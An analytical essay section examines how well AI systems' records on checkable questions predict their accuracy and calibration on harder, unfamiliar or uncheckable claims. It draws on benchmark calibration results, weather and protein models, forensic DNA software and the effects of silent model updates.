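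Garg and colleagues still offer a practical method for estimating accuracy on unchecked answers. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of checked answers above it equals the share that were correct. For the record with 95.2% accuracy, 95.2% of the answers would lie above the threshold. If only 75% of the new answers do, the method predicts 75% accuracy. In tests on image and text data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

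But the researchers could establish this only because they had the answers to the supposedly new questions. The method relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. It would fail for a model that was just as confident about false earthquake forecasts as about textbook facts, and nobody would notice until the forecasts could be checked. More recent guarantees have a similar limit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives minimum accuracy levels for small specialized language models, and these are well above the models' accuracy before the specialized training. The guarantees apply only if the questions people ask come from the same distribution as the training questions.

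### How checking selects the claims

For most claims, whatever makes them checkable also makes them different from claims nobody can check, so the checked ones are not a random sample. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse in 2130 is an exception. It is about as safe as a forecast for next year, although few people alive today will be able to check it.

For one thing, checkable claims tend to be easier. Testers can write an answer key only for questions that somebody has answered or will be able to answer soon. They can throw out questions that models find easy, but they can't replace them with questions that everyone has failed to answer. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that models can sometimes answer questions that people can't, so this reason is weaker for some subjects than for others.

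Checkable claims also tend to be closer to published knowledge. Even if a test question has never appeared in print, textbooks and papers probably contain the facts and methods needed to answer it, and a model may have learned from many solutions to similar problems. But if nobody has ever established whether quiet faults of a certain type rupture, the model could not have learned the answer from any text and would have to infer it from less direct evidence.

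The third difference comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and a program compares its final answer with a reference answer. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Because this method requires answers that a program can check, developers can train a model on the same kinds of questions that testers find easiest to score.

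Progress seems to have followed this pattern. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that such work is easy to verify automatically and that the speedup may not extend to tasks harder to verify. The fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on that setting, though this measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

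Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how far gains in automatically graded areas will carry over to others. If they carry over only partly, a model's record could improve much faster than its reliability on claims nobody can check, and each new record would be a worse guide to that reliability than the last. Sometimes the gains don't even carry over to other tests of the same skill. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a standard training method improved models' scores on two collections of programming problems, but not on programming tests they hadn't trained on. Two methods that concentrated on learning from failed attempts produced gains that did carry over, so the outcome depends partly on how developers train the model.

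### Could one general ability produce both kinds of answer?

Defenders of the record can reasonably reply that a model uses the same knowledge and reasoning for questions we can check and questions we can't, so its success on the first is evidence about the second. People judge one another this way too. A hospital hires a doctor partly on exam results, even though many of her patients will have problems that no exam covered.

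In the theory's terms, the reply is an attempt to supply the missing assumption about the shift. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether that assumption is true. The researchers trained copies of a small language model with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts. Some copies got math problems, and a program checked their answers. Others got open-ended conversation prompts, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored their responses.

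| Training | Math test | Programming test | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Math, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation column shows how often a judge preferred the model's reply to a standard one, adjusted for length. Training on math greatly improved programming, although the math problems contained almost no programming, and training on conversation improved math nearly as much as training on math did. Both results support the idea of a common ability. But the last two models have almost identical scores on the checkable tests, math and programming, and nobody could have predicted from those scores that one would score twice as high as the other on open-ended conversation.

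The experiment is limited evidence about unverifiable claims. The models were small, and the conversation score measures which reply a judge prefers, so a persuasive falsehood could score well. The experiment does show that two models can have the same record on one kind of task and differ greatly on another.

Studies of whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones also disagree. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy examples often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard examples. Kordi and colleagues used finer levels of difficulty and found that training helped most at neighboring levels and less as the gap widened, sometimes leaving a model worse than it was without the training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) helps explain why such results vary.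 Training on short problems usually improved performance on longer ones written in the same form. But the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different form, so a claim can be unfamiliar to a model without being harder.

These studies measure whether training on easy problems *improves* performance on hard ones, but a listener wants to know how often the model is right about hard claims. A model could improve from 10% to 30% on hard problems and still be wrong most of the time.

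*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's software and reasoning tasks varied widely in length, which may explain why a human measure worked so much better there than it did for Kordi and colleagues' exam questions. More recently, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate fell from 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours to 35% on those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of task seems to matter too, since the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

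In November 2026 METR added tasks whose results require human judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that the length of checkable tasks that models could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best design, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models are improving at both kinds of work, as we would expect if both drew on a common ability, but their success on checkable tasks gave little indication of how good their designs would be. There were only a few judgment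 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Pass-or-fail grading can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over about three years, on reproducing an AI safety experiment, and checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The researcher thinks this suggests that work may look unverifiable today partly because the attempts are still so poor. That is a fair point, but it rests on one task, and the researcher could write the 14 requirements only because the correct experiment was already known.

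Defenders of the record would have a much stronger case if a model's accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as questions got harder. Kordi and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*))

In a test on a family of models whose results had not been used to estimate difficulty, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest, as a common ability should produce. But each question's difficulty was calculated from how many models answered it correctly, which requires an answer key, so nobody can place the earthquake forecast on that scale. Difficulty can also be measured by how long a human needs to solve a problem. This doesn't require a key in the same way, but the time is hard to estimate for a problem no human has solved. Lewis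 (2026), in *General capability*, adds that every available measure of AI capability is an imperfect proxy, so a trend may look smooth on one scale and not on another.

Testers can still check how well a model's record predicts its accuracy on harder questions. They can set aside the hardest questions they have answers to, predict the model's accuracy on them from its results on easier ones, and then check the prediction. They can also record the model's confidence in claims that nobody can check yet, and score those claims when a new instrument or a faster computer makes checking possible. If the predictions keep coming true across subjects and kinds of question, a listener has some reason to expect the pattern to hold for questions slightly harder than those already checked.

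Even then, the curve would rarely justify using the record's average accuracy for unchecked claims. Suppose a model's accuracy on four levels of difficulty is 98%, 95%, 88% and 73%. These figures fit the formula if difficulty rises by one unit per level, which puts accuracy at the fifth level at 50%. A well-calibrated model would state about 50% confidence there, and one that still stated 90% would be wrong five times as often as its confidence implied.

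## How accuracy and calibration hold up on harder and unfamiliar cases

Researchers have measured how systems with good records perform on harder or less familiar cases. The best evidence comes from language models, weather models and models of proteins, because the right answers in those fields eventually became known. Forensic DNA software provides a contrast, since courts rely on its results for samples whose true contents may never be known.

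### Language models on a harder exam

When leading language models began to score above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, with the help of nearly 1,000 experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam's 2,500 questions, which have short, definite answers and of which 41% are mathematical. Every question is supposed to have a known answer, so the exam can't directly test claims nobody can check, but it can show whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

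In the first results, confidence didn't fall nearly enough. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points, while o1 answered 8% correctly and had an error of 83. These figures come from a variant of the expected calibration error. Instead of averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, testers average the squares of the gaps and take the square root:

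RMS calibration error = √[Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*) × (average confidence in bin *k* − share correct in bin *k*)²]

RMS calibration error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is never smaller than the ordinary calibration error for the same bins. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its RMS error. GPT-4o's result is what a model would get if it stated about 92% confidence every time and was nearly always wrong.

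Later models have done much better on accuracy and somewhat better on calibration. In February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.9% with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.4% with an error of 46. By autumn, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, had reached 54.8% with an error of 39. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which excludes questions with images, lists a similar top score of 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5.

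The next two models on the Scale Labs leaderboard had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The May 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the second model as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The first model was much better at lowering its confidence on questions it was likely to get wrong, so severe overconfidence is avoidable even on difficult questions.

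Some of the same models have also taken *ConfidenceBench* (2026), an easier 200-question multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The table compares their results on the two tests.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.9% | 50 points (RMS) |
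| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.4% | 46 points (RMS) |

The two tests use different formulas, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but that can't account for most of a fivefold difference. Anyone who had relied on the easier test would have thought both models' confidence nearly matched their accuracy, and would have had no reason to expect errors of 46 to 50 points on expert questions.

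The newest models do much better on the exam. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the exam's makers released on 22 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises toward 90%, so a lower error on these questions would be weak evidence that the models had become better at recognizing their own mistakes.

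### How much of the error came from the exam itself

The exam's makers accepted a question for review only if leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. This removed questions those models could answer, so the first results exaggerate their overconfidence. Models released later were not used in the filtering, although they may share some of the older models' weaknesses.

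The same filter favors questions with wrong answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the question passes. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and some 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers. If 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong official answer and all of these got through, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The reviewers would have had to find most of those errors to bring the rate back down to 5%.

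Many of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology are evidently wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, reported in 2025 that published evidence directly conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects. The exam's makers checked a health-related subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a stricter rule closer to FutureHouse's.

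In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam to see how much such errors matter. Their experts approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. On text-only questions where they had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Across all the text-only questions, its calibration error fell from 45 points to 36, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 40 to 32.

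Known faults in the exam therefore accounted for about a fifth of these two models' measured calibration error. The true share could be larger, because the 689 uncertain questions may contain more faults. It could also be smaller, because the researchers used AI models' answers to help find and repair errors. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer key may still favor answers that models tend to give. The seven models were still considerably overconfident on the repaired questions, with calibration errors of 27 to 47 points.

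Models were slightly less confident when a question was faulty. When experts repaired the problem statement, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. This makes sense, since a question with a missing condition is harder to answer. But a difference of a few points would be easy to overlook in a single answer.

### Unfamiliar questions that are not difficult

Even simple questions can be unfamiliar to a model. *MSQA* (2026) tests models on simple factual questions from many languages and cultures. Most of the models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, had an expected calibration error of 39 points. Its error on ConfidenceBench was less than 9 points by the same type of formula, though the two benchmarks may use different bins and numbers of answer options. People who grew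 up in the relevant culture might find many of the MSQA questions easy, so here too, how hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

The way a question presents its evidence also affects calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of AI agents that answer questions from documents, compared clean material with material in which the relevant evidence was buried. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The audit also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all of its answers fell between 90% and 100% confidence, so its stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones in either condition.

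Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tests models on questions that people find trivial, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they got all four questions in a family right only 85.8% of the time.

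Some of that drop is simple multiplication, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time. It is more useful to know that 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led the test with 92.4%. The same model had scored 72.2% on HLE-Diamond, whose questions nearly everyone would get wrong. A model that can answer most of those questions and still miscount mugs has no single level of ability that a listener could use to predict whether its next answer will be right.

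A coding record would be an even worse guide to the exam. Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software engineering tasks, but 53.2% on HLE-Diamond.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In most language model tests, we don't know how much similar material was in the training data. Weather researchers can control this. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from a model's training data and then tested whether it could forecast some of them. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

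The researchers trained four versions of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast global weather from past weather maps. They trained the first on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and the second on the same years without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes on the standard hurricane scale. For the third they left out those storms only in the North Atlantic, and for the fourth only in the western Pacific. They then tested all four on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

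All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Sun said this version predicted that a storm was coming but always underestimated its strength, forecasting only a Category 2 hurricane. Someone choosing between the versions by their global scores could not have told which one would make this dangerous error.

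The two regional versions did better. A model trained on strong storms in the Pacific but not in the North Atlantic still showed some skill at forecasting strong Atlantic storms. The researchers found this surprising, because the input data include location information that could have tied what the model learned to one region. An unfamiliar ocean therefore hurt the forecasts much less than an unfamiliar storm strength did. A listener needs facts like this to choose a reference class, and this one took an experiment to discover.

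The experiment tested only one model, FourCastNet, which was no longer among the best by 2025, on one type of extreme weather. The researchers expect similar models to have the same weakness because they learn in similar ways, but they didn't test them. FourCastNet also gives a single forecast with no stated confidence, so the experiment measured accuracy but couldn't show whether a confidence score would have given a warning.

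### A model that got the path right and the strength wrong

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both a leading physics-based weather model and an AI model. The AI model had an uneven record in the 2025 hurricane season. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, it predicted storm paths better than the physics-based model and had smaller track errors than the official US forecasts. But its intensity forecasts had essentially no skill, and Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, describes them as worse than a simple forecast from past averages.

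Coarse weather maps show the wide-area winds that largely determine a storm's path, but they blur the small core that determines its strength. The European model learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is too coarse to capture this core. It was also trained to keep average error low, which can favor forecasts of weak storms. Suppose a core with 140-knot winds is equally likely to pass over either of two places, and the place it misses will have 60-knot winds. Forecasting 100 knots at both places gives the lowest expected squared error, but it describes a much weaker storm than the one coming.

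Google DeepMind's hurricane model avoided much of this problem because its developers also trained it on historical records of storms' maximum winds. In 2025 it beat the official US intensity forecasts at most ranges. Lowry reports that by early September 2026 it was also beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. This is consistent with the experiment with the hidden storms, since the DeepMind model had learned from earlier, very strong storms.

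In 2025, even this model struggled with rapid strengthening at shorter range, although it gave the best probabilities of any model two to three days ahead. A listener would probably have guessed the opposite, because tomorrow's weather is usually easier to predict than weather three days away.

Traditional models can fail on unusual storms too. Hurricane Melissa, the most destructive Atlantic storm of 2025, raised the main American physics-based model's average track error by roughly 20 to 30% for forecasts four to seven days ahead. The model had repeatedly forecast that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. One storm can affect the average this much because successive forecasts of it tend to share the same mistake, much as answers to clustered test questions do.

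Forecasters often judge uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. If the runs spread out widely, the forecast is doubtful. But this method misses errors that all the runs share. If the model makes strong storms too weak, for example, the runs can agree closely and all be wrong. The European Centre introduced a correction for its single-run AI forecasts in August 2026, but Lowry told readers to remain wary of the ensemble's intensity forecasts, which the correction did not yet cover.

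### How well AlphaFold's confidence matched experiments

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, called residues. It also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, where scores above 90 mean very high confidence. The score estimates how closely the predicted local structure will match the real one, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Researchers can still test it much as they would test a probability, by checking whether the parts with high scores are accurate.

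In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with 102 electron density maps from X-ray crystallography, which show where the atoms in a crystal are. They made the maps without reference to existing models of the proteins, so that earlier assumptions about the shapes would not influence the comparison.

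Many predictions fitted the maps very well, but their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures experimenters had worked out. Some of the difference came from slight bending across the whole molecule, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.67.

AlphaFold's confidence scores were informative, because errors tended to be larger where confidence was lower. But even the most confident parts had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about 10% of them had errors serious enough to make them unusable for detailed work such as drug design. These were early results from one version of AlphaFold, and some mismatches may reflect real flexibility, since a protein can take different shapes in different crystals. A biologist can still use the 10% figure to estimate how often to expect a serious error at the highest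 level of confidence, at least for proteins like those in the study.

### New structures that were not new in kind

Later systems predict how a protein binds to a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug. Developers often test them on structures published after the systems' training data ended. This rules out the simplest form of leakage, in which the training data contains the exact answers. But biologists often determine the structure of a familiar protein with a slightly different molecule attached, so a new structure may closely resemble hundreds of ones in the training data.

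Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of resemblance to training data in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* They collected 2,600 high-quality structures that came out after the training cutoff of four leading systems, including AlphaFold 3. They then compared the systems' success at different levels of similarity, based on how closely each structure's binding site and the ligand's position in it resembled anything in the training data.

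The systems did well on cases that resembled their training data, but much worse as the resemblance decreased. The researchers concluded that the systems largely memorize how ligands bind. The systems did worst on ligands that had appeared in only one binding site during training. They did moderately better on common helper molecules that bind to many different proteins, perhaps because the training data included more varied examples of them.

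This is a serious problem for drug designers, who often want to know about new molecules and sites that nobody has studied. It also weakens a common defense of test scores, which is that questions about events after a model's training ended can't have leaked into the training data. Such questions can still be easy versions of old ones. To learn how a language model will do on unfamiliar claims, testers would have to sort new questions by their similarity to the training data as well as by date, which is difficult when the developer keeps that data secret.

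Unfamiliar cases may be harder for reasons other than their unfamiliarity, so even a system that understood the chemistry perfectly might do somewhat worse on them. A low success rate on these cases therefore doesn't prove that a system has only memorized. But for someone deciding whether to trust the next prediction, the size of the drop matters more than its cause.

### DNA mixtures whose contents nobody knows

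In all these examples, researchers could eventually compare the system's output with an answer. Forensic laboratories often can't. A swab from a gun or a door handle may contain DNA from several people in unequal amounts, and some of it may have decayed. Software analyzes the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA data, if an unknown person contributed instead)

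A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. The court still has to multiply this ratio by the odds based on the other evidence, and the same is true of a model's surprising assertions.

Laboratories can test the software on mixtures they have made themselves. They also have a simple check on very large ratios. If the software's probabilities are right, someone who did not contribute to a mixture should get a ratio of *x* or more at most once in *x* comparisons. A laboratory could compare a mixture with thousands of known non-contributors and count how many get a ratio above 1,000. But anything that goes wrong with that mixture can affect all the comparisons, so even a million of them might reveal little about how the software performs on a different kind of mixture.

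In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review first issued as a draft in 2021, Butler and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argue that nobody can call DNA mixture software reliable or unreliable in general, because its performance depends on the sample. It varies with how many people contributed, how much DNA each left, how far the sample has decayed and how much the contributors' DNA overlaps. A court therefore needs to know whether the laboratory tested the software on known samples similar to the one in the case. The review found too little public data for outsiders to assess this.

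Testing every combination of conditions takes many samples. Suppose a laboratory distinguishes one to five contributors, four amounts of DNA, four patterns of unequal contribution and three degrees of decay. That makes 240 combinations, so 1,000 test samples would provide only about four for each. Analysts must also estimate how many people contributed to a crime sample, so they may not be sure which combination it belongs to.

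Biedermann recounts that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a US advisory group, pointed out in 2016 that an examiner can misapply a method that is valid in principle. He adds that it is also difficult to decide whether a particular case falls within the method's "range of validation". For DNA mixtures, the council considered the published evidence adequate only for a narrow range of cases, including mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

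The issue soon reached court in a Michigan case. Software called STRmix calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times as probable if Daniel Gissantaner had contributed to it as if he had not, but his supposed share of the three-person mixture was only about 7%. A federal trial judge excluded the evidence, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. The appeals court decided that a jury could hear the evidence, which requires less than showing that the figure of 49 million was accurate.

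In another federal case, two programs gave opposite results for the same DNA evidence. As Thompson reports in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favor of the suspect *not* having contributed, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favor of his having contributed. Thompson traced the disagreement to differences in the programs' assumptions, their thresholds for counting a signal as real, and their estimates of each person's share of the DNA. At least one of the results was badly misleading, but nobody could have detected that from either ratio alone. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a large ratio can depend on assumptions that another well-tested program doesn't use.

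### When confidence scores gave a warning

AlphaFold's confidence scores gave the most useful warnings. Its developers trained it to predict its own accuracy by comparing its structures with known ones, so the scores reflected many kinds of mistake it had made. They were least helpful for finding the errors that remained among the highest-scoring predictions. Language models varied much more, with calibration errors of 20 and 51 points at equal accuracy. A listener therefore needs evidence of how well a particular model's confidence matches its accuracy on hard questions, since results from another model or an easier test may be a poor substitute.

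A system's confidence was least useful when one fault affected everything it produced. Repeated runs of the European weather model could agree on a storm that was too weak, and a DNA program could give an enormous likelihood ratio because of an assumption built into all its calculations. Comparing independently designed systems is a better way to find such faults. The disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele would have alerted a court to a possible fault, though it could not show which program was right.

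For protein-ligand systems, low similarity to the training data was a separate warning sign of errors. Similarity can sometimes be measured before the answer is known, and it can help find errors that a confidence score misses. But users have to compare the right features, and the hidden-storm experiment shows that these aren't always obvious.

What people could do about the failures depended heavily on how soon they learned the right answers. Forecasters learn a hurricane's strength within days, so one season was enough to reveal the European model's bias. Protein researchers had to wait for new experiments, which then gave them error rates they could apply to later predictions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the later answers showed that some apparent mistakes were actually the examiners' errors. In DNA cases, a confession or new evidence may eventually suggest who left the sample but rarely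 reveals how much each person contributed, so laboratories learn mainly from mixtures they make themselves.

Seismologists can't make a fault with a known future, but testers could borrow the design of the hidden-storm experiment by training a language model only on texts written before 1960, then asking it how likely it is that the continents move. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected that idea at the time and accepted it within about a decade. With enough such claims, including rejected ideas that stayed rejected, testers could measure how often a model was right when it disagreed with most experts in a field. There might be too few old texts to train a strong model, and the test would cover only disputes that have since been settled. It would still resemble the earthquake forecast more than thousands of questions from a current textbook would.

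## Whose record it is after a model update

Even a record on the right kind of question is useful only if it belongs to the system making the new claim. This is the argument's third premise, and a developer can make it false by replacing a model without renaming it.

On 17 October 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the build of its V4.1 Flash model that customers reach under the name deepseek-flash. The previous build had been released on 10 September. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the new build scored 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, up from 36.8%. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on one's own computers, notes that only the weights changed. Someone who tested deepseek-flash in September and relied on it in November would have been using a different version from the one she tested, even if she had not changed her own software.

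Such replacements are routine. Between May 2024 and April 2026, an older name, deepseek-chat, referred to 11 different builds, one after another, each lasting about ten weeks on average.

DeepSeek announced these changes, but developers don't always tell users what they have altered. In an early study of the problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, and people outside OpenAI could not see what had caused the drop.

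### What has to stay the same

Giving a model tools can change its score more than new weights do. With tools, the September build of V4.1 Flash scored 63.9% on the same exam, 27 points higher than without them. The new weights in October raised the score by only about six points.

Instructions also affect a model's record, especially its calibration. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek Flash model and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions and compared several ways of asking how sure they were. When DeepSeek's model stated its confidence along with its answer, its calibration error was 2.9 points. When the researchers asked in a separate request how likely the same answer was to be right, the error was 13.3 points because the model was underconfident. Its average confidence was 78%, but 91% of its answers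 were correct.

Even small changes to the second request, such as asking for the probability on a scale from 0 to 100 or asking how likely the answer was to be wrong, moved the stated confidence by four to eight points on average. They also pushed 4 to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. The study used only 99 questions per model, and each model made fewer than ten mistakes, so its estimates of calibration error are rough. But the answers stayed fixed while the wording changed, so the experiment does show that the wording of the request affects the stated confidence.

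Users can also set how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and Artificial Analysis lists the settings separately. The difference can be small, as with Claude Fable 5.1, which was only one point more accurate at its highest setting than at the next one down. Some products also have a fallback, a second model that takes over when the main one doesn't answer. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience results listed Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. If Anthropic had changed the fallback, the score could have changed even though Fable 5 had not.

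Testers can't always control these details. Meyer and colleagues couldn't set Claude Sonnet 5's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, so they had to accept whatever Anthropic had chosen. The same model name can also mean different builds on different services, as it did for a while after DeepSeek replaced the preview build of V4 Flash on 31 July 2026. Tencent Cloud (2026) told its customers that it would keep serving the preview under the name deepseek-v4-flash for the time being, so that the new build could be fully validated.

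Taken literally, the requirement that nothing change would make some records useless within a day, because a model that searches the web relies on pages that change constantly. A more practical test is whether a change could noticeably affect how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Small updates to a search index probably couldn't, at least for questions about settled facts.

People don't meet the strict standard either. The seismologist learns new methods and forgets old ones, and after thirty years may reason quite differently from how she did as a student. But she usually changes gradually, so her work from last year is a good guide to her work this year. She also remains answerable for her past claims. If she now thinks the quiet fault is harmless, her colleagues can ask what changed her mind, and her earlier mistake will count against her.

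A new model version's claims can contradict the previous version's, and no explanation is required. The developer could take responsibility for both versions' claims, but may no longer run the old version or know why it made a particular claim.

An update does not make the old version's claims any less credible. If the old version made an earthquake forecast in January and the developer retired that version in March, its record applies to the forecast just as well as before. Only the new version's claims lack a record. If the new version agrees with the old forecast, its agreement adds less support than an independent expert's would, since the two versions probably learned from much of the same text.

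### How far scores move between versions

An update can greatly change how a model handles questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest reasoning setting. Astra was no less accurate than Sol.

DeepSeek's July update is a cleaner comparison. The company kept the architecture and size of V4 Flash and repeated only the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy stayed at 37% while the hallucination rate fell by 11 points to 84%. Out of 1,000 questions, each build would get about 370 right, but the old one would get about 600 wrong and the new one about 530. The new build seems to have about the same knowledge as the old one but to decline to answer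 more often. A listener could safely have applied the old build's accuracy to the new one, but the old hallucination rate would have been 11 points too high.

Updates can also make this behavior worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. So a listener can't assume a new version is as reliable in every respect as the one it replaced.

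These changes are a reason to doubt that calibration will hold after an update. Hallucination rates aren't calibration scores, but both depend on how well a model detects gaps in its knowledge.

In September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily redirected the name deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) describes as part of a new family with a different architecture. Someone who kept sending questions to that name from July to September would have used three builds, with net scores on AA-Omniscience of −23, −16 and −5. The last figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. Part of the rise from −16 to −5 may be due to the grader, which Artificial Analysis had changed in between.

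### When the test changes and the model doesn't

The AI model that grades AA-Omniscience can change as well. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader and updated its published scores. Earlier that year, it had replaced another grader because the maker had withdrawn it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

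Artificial Analysis (2026) called the August effect small. Most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, although one gained 2.7 points, and changes to the grading of other tests contributed to these movements. But hallucination rate made up only 4% of the index at the time, so a ten-point rise in that rate would have lowered a model's index by just 0.4. The small movements are reassuring about overall rankings, but they don't show that each model's hallucination rate stayed the same under the new grader.

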